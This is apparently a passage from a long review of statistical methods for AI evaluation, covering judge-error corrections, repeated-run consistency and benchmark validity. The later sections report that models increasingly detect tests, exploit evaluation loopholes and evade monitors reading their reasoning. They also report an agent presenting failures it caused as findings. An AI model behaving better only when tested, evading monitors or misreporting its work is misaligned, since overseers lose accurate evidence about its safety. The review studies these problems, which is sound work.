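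Dorner and colleagues measured how much a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. These results come from models available in 2024, but the theorem is about relative accuracy, so it still applies when a new model is better than its judge. It doesn't rule out larger reductions on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

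Chen and colleagues' test on real data also shows little gain from using a judge. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Arena matches between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pair had between 414 and 494 human votes, and 10% of these served as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is close to no information, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the 41 to 49 labels alone. That would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges made the estimates no more precise. This is unsurprising, since the judges' $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46.

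*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit that compared model judges with workers' ratings, reached a similar result. Estimates that combined the judge with some human labels typically varied as much as estimates from those labels alone, and their intervals were wider at every labelling budget. Recalibrating the judges' scores against the workers' ratings almost eliminated the average bias. But a constant fitted to the human ratings, without any judge, did about as well, so an accurate corrected average is not evidence that the judge contributed anything.

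### Error rates that depend on the model

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with the model whose responses it is judging. Dorner and colleagues cite research showing that language models rate their own outputs more favourably than other models'. Judges also tend to prefer long responses and lists regardless of quality, and their choices depend on the order of the options. A judge that favours long responses will accept a larger share of the wrong answers from a model that writes at length, so its specificity is lower for that model.

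Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time. For model B, the judge has the usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. Model A comes from the judge's family, and the judge is more lenient with it, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6. Model A scores 73% and model B scores 66%, a false lead of seven points. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the judge's error rates on model B, A's score becomes 72% and B's becomes 60%, so the false lead grows to 12 points. Correcting A's score with the judge's error rates on model A gives 60%.

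A judge can also treat models differently without favouring any style or family. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each response with its own answer. If several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, and the best model gets the lowest score. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but when Llama 3 70B supplied the answers for MMLU, the order of the ten leading models changed substantially, even though Llama was right 79% of the time.

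Favouritism is hard to detect with few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by four language models were in a catalogue. One of the four models came from the same company as the judge. The judge's average bias was −4.1 points on that model's titles and −3.9 on the others', which suggests no favouritism. On the Amazon catalogue alone, the judge was seven points too strict with its own company's model, but that figure is based on 14 items. The paper acknowledges that neither comparison had enough data to settle the question.

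Some researchers try to correct the judge before averaging its verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a mismatch between the judge's confidence and its accuracy on some group of responses, such as those from models in its own family. It adjusts the judge's outputs for many groups at once. The adjustment reduced the mismatch in tests on pairwise preferences, including for groups the method was not given. An evaluator would still need labels for a new model to know whether the adjustment works for it.

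### One calibration set for two models

Because Rogan–Gladen uses only the judge's error rates, an evaluator might estimate them once and reuse them for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when the rates differ. With a shared calibration set, the estimated difference between two models is

$$\hat{a}_A - \hat{a}_B = \frac{\hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_B}{J}$$

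As long as $J$ is positive, this always has the same sign as the difference in raw scores. If the judge has put the models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and enlarges the gap. When the rates come from model B, the bias in A's corrected score is

$$\frac{a_A\,(q_{1,A} - q_{1,B}) - (1-a_A)(q_{0,A} - q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

so a small difference in error rates matters a great deal when $J$ is low. Fiedler simulated two models five points apart, with $J$ at 0.3 for one of them. Once the other model's $J$ reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

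Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's responses only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

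| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. The difference in raw scores already had the wrong sign, and dividing it by Qwen's $J$ of 0.38 made the error more than twice as large. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but Gemma's $J$ was only 0.09, so the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to use. A second judge, Gemma 4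 31B, showed the same pattern.

PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and got the sign right, but it overestimated Gemma's lead and its interval narrowly missed the true value. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions. In this one random split, those questions probably favoured Gemma more than the rest did.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between models, both with confidence intervals. A difference clearly away from zero, as in biology, is a strong warning against sharing a calibration set. An interval that includes zero is only weak reassurance. In mathematics the interval included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were nearly equal.

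Comparing $J$ between models also does not detect simple leniency toward one of them. If a judge's sensitivity is 0.1 higher for one model and its specificity 0.1 lower, $J$ is the same for both models, but with a $J$ of 0.6 the shared correction would overstate that model's accuracy by 17 points. Similarly, on Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, partly offset by a higher sensitivity for Gemma, and the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction gave 20.8. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

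### Designing the calibration set

The safest calibration set is a random sample of each model's own responses to the evaluation questions. This satisfies the assumptions of PPI++ and avoids applying error rates estimated on one model to another. It is also expensive, because people must label responses from every new model. Changing the judge requires no new labels, since the evaluator can run the new judge on the responses that people have already labelled.

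A random sample may contain too few wrong answers to estimate specificity. Of 200 responses from a model with 95% accuracy, about ten will be wrong. A specificity of 0.7 estimated from ten responses has a standard error of 14 points. The catalogue study had only three labelled titles that were missing from its MovieLens film catalogue, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gave impossible negative rates in three of four cases.

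Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with about ten correct and ten incorrect responses, followed by a deliberate choice of how many more of each to label. When the judge is fairly accurate, the shortest interval comes from

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

For the example judge and a model with 90% accuracy, about a quarter of the labelled responses should be incorrect, compared with a tenth in a random sample. Nobody knows which responses are incorrect before labelling them, so this approach works best with existing labels.

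Selecting responses by the judge's verdict instead would distort the estimated error rates. Suppose the evaluator labels 100 responses that the example judge accepted and 100 that it rejected, from a model with 60% accuracy. The evaluator would estimate sensitivity and specificity at about 82% each, instead of 90% and 70%, and the corrected score would be 75%. The evaluator can still use the sample by weighting each group by its share of all responses. The judge accepts 66% of responses overall, and about 82% of accepted responses and 18% of rejected ones are correct, so the accuracy is 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 0.18, or about 60%.

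If a judge's errors depend on a known feature, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating those errors separately for each group, such as short and long responses, and combining the corrected results. Each group needs enough human labels.

The people who label the responses should not see the judge's verdicts. The form in the catalogue study showed them, which could bias the labels towards those verdicts, as noted in the paper. The judge would then appear more accurate than it is, and the correction would be too small.

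A pilot can also show whether to use the judge. If its verdicts correlate with the human labels at 0.3, using the judge helps at most as much as collecting 10% more labels, and the evaluator may do better to spend the money on more labels instead. At a correlation of 0.9, using the judge can help as much as having up to five times as many labels.

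## Average scores and consistency in repeated use

Even an unbiased and precise score is an average, and it hides the run-to-run variation that users still experience.

Suppose two agents each average 80% on a benchmark. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always solves the same 80% of the tasks and never solves the others.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt at a random task | 80% | 80% |
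| Five successes in five attempts at the same task | 33% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts at the same task | 99.97% | 80% |
| One success on each of five different tasks | 33% | 33% |

Agent A's chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Agent B's chance is the same for five attempts as for one. This difference matters when the same request keeps coming back, for instance from many customers of one airline, but not to someone who brings a new task every time, as the last row shows.

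Agent B's failures are also easier to manage. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a company can identify and deal with a fixed set of failing tasks, but can't do this if different tasks fail in each run.

### The all-of-k success rate

The all-of-$k$ success rate is the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $M$ tasks, it is

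$$R_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k$$

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure as pass^k. The benchmark tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in one attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts.

Raising the average to the power $k$ usually gives a much lower figure, here 0.61⁸, or 2%. The two figures are equal only if every task has the same chance of success. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example in which an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest. Its average is 35%, and 0.35³ is 4%. The correct rate of three successes in three attempts is 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³, or 13%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks.

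For two attempts, the rate at which both succeed is the average success rate minus the run-to-run variance, because $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. An evaluator who has already separated run-to-run variance from other variance can therefore compute this rate directly.

Anthropic's guide illustrates the measure with an agent that has a 75% chance of success per attempt, which gives it a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This is correct for a single task. If 75% is the average over a benchmark, the average chance of three successes in a row could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The guide also describes this kind of score as falling to 0% by ten attempts, which need not happen if the agent solves some tasks every time.

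Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks. Raising its 66.5% average to the power 20 would have predicted 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, succeeded in 51.7% of single attempts but in all 20 on only 10.9% of tasks. The gap between the models was 15 percentage points for one attempt and 37 for all 20.

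Qwen also solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so most of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes do. Training can make a model succeed on such tasks more often. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in the five business areas, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts did not change significantly.

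### Estimating the rate from repeated runs

If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the unbiased estimate of $p^k$ is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs and $k = 5$, it is 56/252, or 22%. The evaluator computes it for each task and then averages over tasks. The formula requires at least $k$ runs per task.

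The simpler formula $(c/n)^k$ gives estimates that are too high on average, even though its 33% for the same task is correct if the true chance of success is 80%. At that chance, ten runs can produce anywhere from about five to ten successes, and raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives lucky results more weight than unlucky ones. Over many repetitions, the simpler formula averages 41%, while the unbiased formula averages the correct 33%.

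Extra runs also reduce random error. For 100 tasks like this one, the standard error of the all-of-five rate is 4.7 points with five runs per task and 2.9 points with ten. These figures exclude error from the choice of tasks.

Evaluators can report the at-least-once rate beside the all-of-$k$ rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, interprets a wide gap between the two rates as a sign that success depends heavily on chance differences between attempts.

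### Whether agents have become more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested whether AI agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. They use "reliability" in the engineering sense of dependable behaviour, rather than to mean a share of variance. The March 2026 version of the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and the current version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

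The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers another team had verified. They attempted each task five times. Further tests introduced reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. The study used twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four metrics) | Whether repeated runs match in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
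| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changes of data format, and rewording |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher on the tasks it solves, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order. Their stated confidence came closer to their success rates, and recent models broke fewer rules. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

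The overall score, which leaves out safety so that an average can't hide rare but severe harm, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which limited how far this score could rise. The metric for consistent outcomes is therefore more informative:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(2\hat{p}_i - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of successful runs on task $i$. It is 1 if every run of a task has the same result, even if they all fail, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. Agent B would score 1. Agent A should score 0.36, but with only five runs it would average 0.49, because chance makes the runs on some tasks agree more than they would in the long run.

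The metric also depends on accuracy, although the researchers wanted to separate the two. An agent that solves 10% of tasks can't have a true score below 0.64, while one that solves 50% can score 0. A model can therefore appear to become less consistent just because it no longer fails nearly every task. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

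Their evidence supports the claim that agents have become more accurate on these two benchmarks without becoming dependable. It's weaker evidence of how much consistency has changed in general, since 26 tasks is a small sample and each benchmark used only one harness. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents at ordinary settings may be less consistent.

### Consistency on easy questions

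*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. For one group, the estimate is the product of the four all-of-four estimates:

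$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The five best models each answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% under the strictest score.

| Requirement | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One correct answer to a question | 96.9% |
| Four correct answers to the same question | 95.5% |
| Four correct answers to each of four variants | 85.8% |

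Repeating the same question lowered the score by only about one point. Most of the drop came from requiring correct answers to all four different questions in a group. If the failures had fallen on groups at random, the score would have been about 0.955⁴, or 83%. The 86% therefore does not show that the best models often change their answers to an identical question. When the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed a question, it nearly always failed it on every attempt. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

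Some variants were also much harder for models than others in the same group. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants had 11 wrong answers in total.

The strict score magnifies differences between good models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. The uncertainty in the difference also roughly tripled, so the larger gap is less conclusive than it looks.

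These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, and nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row.

More reasoning before answering improved consistency mainly on text questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about pictures.

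### When to retry, check or require consistency

Agents A and B have the same average score, but which one is better depends on whether failures can be detected. With a perfect check for wrong answers, up to three attempts raise agent A's success rate to 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Agent B stays at 80% because it fails the same tasks each time. Retrying therefore suits tasks with reliable checks, such as code with good unit tests or mathematics with a proof checker.

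An imperfect check helps less. Suppose the check accepts every correct answer but also 30% of wrong ones, and agent A retries until the check accepts an answer. The probability that the final answer is correct is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%, however many attempts the agent makes.

Retrying also works only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage. In the business tasks that Li and colleagues tested, many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Neither the agent's reply nor its individual actions reliably revealed the failure. A company would therefore get Qwen's 89% at-least-once rate from retries only if it could detect each failure and undo the changes.

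Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist people from agents that act alone. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, so an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful. The same agent may be unacceptable if it issues refunds without human review, because each failure reaches a customer. Variation between runs is an advantage for brainstorming.

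Some unattended work needs far more consistency than a benchmark can demonstrate. An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task could still have a true success rate of 84%, which would give it a 3% chance of succeeding in another 20 runs in a row. To have a 90% chance of completing the same job 1,000 times without a failure, an agent can fail only about once in 10,000 attempts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 28,000 runs without a failure.

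## How well scores predict results in deployment

Even 28,000 successful runs would show only how well an agent does that job under test conditions. People who buy or regulate AI systems usually want to forecast results in deployment, such as whether patients will get better advice or programmers will finish sooner. To measure a score's predictive validity, researchers typically correlate the scores of a group of models with a separately measured outcome.

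### How measurement error weakens a correlation

Let $X$ be a model's benchmark score and $Y$ an outcome of its use, such as the share of its code changes that a company keeps. Each is a true score plus random error. If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to both true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, but they do add to the variances. By the definition of reliability, the true scores have standard deviations of $\sigma_X\sqrt{\rho_X}$ and $\sigma_Y\sqrt{\rho_Y}$, so

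$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_X,T_Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = \mathrm{corr}(T_X,T_Y)\,\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Psychometricians call this attenuation. Spearman's correction, which Hardy applied to ratings of mathematics lessons, is the same formula solved for the true correlation.

| Reliability of the benchmark | Reliability of the outcome | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.9 |
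|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.63 even if the true scores were perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.57 is therefore close to the maximum, and a researcher who ignored the noise in the outcome would wrongly conclude that the benchmark was a poor predictor.

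A score's reliability limits how well it can predict results in deployment, but high reliability doesn't guarantee that it predicts them. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 may be unrelated to the outcome, or may stop predicting it when the tasks, users or incentives change. Scores can also correlate highly with success rates in deployment and still differ from them. If every model succeeds in deployment half as often as on the test, the correlation is perfect, but every score is twice the model's success rate in deployment.

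The correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. The earlier test had a reliability of 0.8 in a varied group of models and 0.5 among closely matched ones. If its scores correlate at 0.57 with an outcome in the varied group, they correlate at only about 0.27 among the closely matched models, assuming the errors and the underlying relationship stay the same.

### Different tasks and different users

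*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses 28 cases in which evaluation results gave a misleading picture of real use. In one, a hospital model for predicting sepsis missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong results in internal validation. Because the paper collects failures, it doesn't show how often they occur.

The simplest reason benchmark scores can fail to predict results in deployment is that the mix of tasks changes. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks, while model B succeeds on 70% and 80%. On a benchmark that is four fifths coding and one fifth writing, A scores 84% and B scores 72%. For a user with the opposite mix, A succeeds on 66% of tasks and B on 78%.

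Real indices also hide such differences. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. As Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. An evaluator who knows the mix of tasks in deployment can reweight the results to match it, as long as the benchmark includes every kind of task that matters. Any correction for a judge's errors also needs checking, because those errors may differ between tasks.

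The people using a model add another source of failure. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the United Kingdom received descriptions of medical problems. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they would normally choose.

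| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion. Such losses multiply, so if a model is right 95% of the time when it has the facts, but users supply the facts in 70% of cases and follow correct advice 60% of the time, about 40% of cases end well. Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

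The trial used models from 2024 and ten written scenarios. Newer models may ask better questions, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully than invented ones. The result is still strong evidence that a model's score alone is not an adequate measure of how well a person performs when using it.

Mondal and Bhardwaj add that help during a task can differ from lasting benefit. A student may finish more exercises with an AI tutor but remember less afterwards. Researchers have to test people again without the tool to detect this.

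### Costs that the score leaves out

Unit tests don't measure how easy code is to read or maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked software project maintainers to judge code that had passed such tests.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that five models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

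The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7).

This adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which assumes that maintainers reject some good patches but never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the real gap is wider. METR's standard error also leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with 47 patches. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The gap persists across that range, but its size varies from about 15 to 29 points.

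METR summarises the result by saying that roughly half of passing patches were unfit to merge, but its adjusted averages are closer to four in ten. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were faulted only for poor style.

METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection. This may have overcounted rejections because, as OpenAI points out, developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular fix, and such tests can reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a fix. Correcting for that error rate hardly changed the results, although 27 issues are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

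The study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these disappeared when it included only models that were the best available at their release.

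Whether such a gap matters depends on how much time a failure wastes. Suppose a successful patch saves a programmer 60 minutes and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If a failed patch wastes 30 minutes, the agent saves an average of 24 minutes per task. If it wastes two hours, the programmer loses an average of 12 minutes per task. METR notes that in an earlier study of its own, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when the best models already solved 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

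Epoch AI compared benchmark scores with office work by giving models tasks from its own staff's jobs, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the score is the share of rubric items that a model's output met, judged by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%, but a manager would have rejected or revised all of their outputs, so the score doesn't measure how much of the work they could do. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space for their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

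In November 2026, Hong reported a further round of tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the graded work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

A gap of 17 points between models with nearly equal index scores can arise by chance when there are only a few tasks. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the difference between two models varied across 11 tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% margin of error of about 17. The tasks also come from one employer, and Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because a model could already do it. Removing solved tasks lowers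 the average, so these scores understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

### When experts are the wrong target

METR and Epoch treated expert judgement as the outcome. In some fields, expert judgement is a stand-in for a result that comes later. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether models whose ratings of teaching match experts' ratings can also identify the teachers whose students learn most.

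Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from four American school districts. The models rated seven aspects of teaching under several prompts. Hardy and Kim compared these ratings with those of trained observers and with each teacher's value-added score, which estimates how much more or less students gained in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of lesson pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

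The models agreed with each other more than with the experts. Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not match student learning better, and in many cases they had a more negative relationship with it. Hardy and Kim then combined models, either giving more weight to those that scored better on tests of teaching knowledge or using only the lessons on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the relationship with learning worse.

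Attenuation explains some of this. A value-added score is a noisy estimate that covers a teacher's whole year, while each model saw part of one lesson, so even excellent ratings would correlate weakly with it. But independent random error pulls a correlation towards zero without reversing its sign, so consistently negative results must have another explanation, such as models rewarding a style of talk that sounds like good teaching. Hardy and Kim also tried to control for other differences between classrooms, and their conclusions held.

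They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to help. They split the squared differences between ratings and value-added scores into variance components, and attribute 7% of the variation to the choice of model and 2% to the choice of prompt. But the 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%, so prompts could matter a great deal. Two of the largest components, at 19% and 14%, are interactions in which particular models make larger errors on particular lessons. These support the view that no model is reliably better than the rest, but they are errors that models don't share. An analysis that kept the direction of each error gave better evidence of a shared error, since models tended to err in the same direction on the same lesson.

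The data cover only two grades and one subject. The experts watched video while the models read text, which could explain some of their disagreement. That difference is less likely to explain why the models' scores did not track student learning more closely when they agreed more with the experts.

### Leaked answers and recognised tests

Two other errors arise because the model may have seen the test before or may detect that it is being tested. If a model would solve 60% of new questions but has seen the answers to a fifth of the test and gets all of those right, it scores 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. The extra eight points don't carry over to deployment. GPT-5.2's knowledge of release-note details about a SWE-bench task is a sign of this kind of leak.

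Test recognition matters most in safety evaluations, where a model might behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real cases and unrecognised tests, but in 0.5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.4%. If a new version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 0.7%, and the model appears about twice as safe even though it behaves the same in deployment.

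The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI gave a recent example in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety testing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

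Signs that a model is aware of being tested don't prove that it behaves differently in deployment. Evaluators can look for a difference by making tests more realistic or by comparing test results with records of real use. If a model concealed its awareness, both the awareness and its effects would be harder to measure.

### Evidence that benchmarks do predict

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured how far this extends to economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. The data came from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis and covered 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

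Zhu held out each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.88. Using three factors instead of the average raised the variance explained to 81%. The improvement was statistically significant overall and for three of the four benchmarks, but the average predicted better than the factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

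A factor analysis appears to contradict this result. Factor analysis tests whether a small number of underlying abilities can explain why scores rise and fall together. By the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the data supported only one, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The two results are compatible. A pattern counted as a second factor only if it was stronger than random data of the same size would produce, which is hard to meet with 96 rows, and a weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. This suggests that the whole set measures more than one thing, but it doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special.

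The 77% is good evidence that a new benchmark will rank a varied group of models much as existing ones do. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because the predicted outcome was another benchmark on the same leaderboard and the eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks. Time also explains part of the result, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Release timing and model scale alone explained 46% of the variance, but the trend over time doesn't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month.

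Rising benchmark scores have correctly predicted the direction of change in AI agents' results on paid freelance work. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare agents' work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. When the index began in 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though better supporting software contributed to the gain. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

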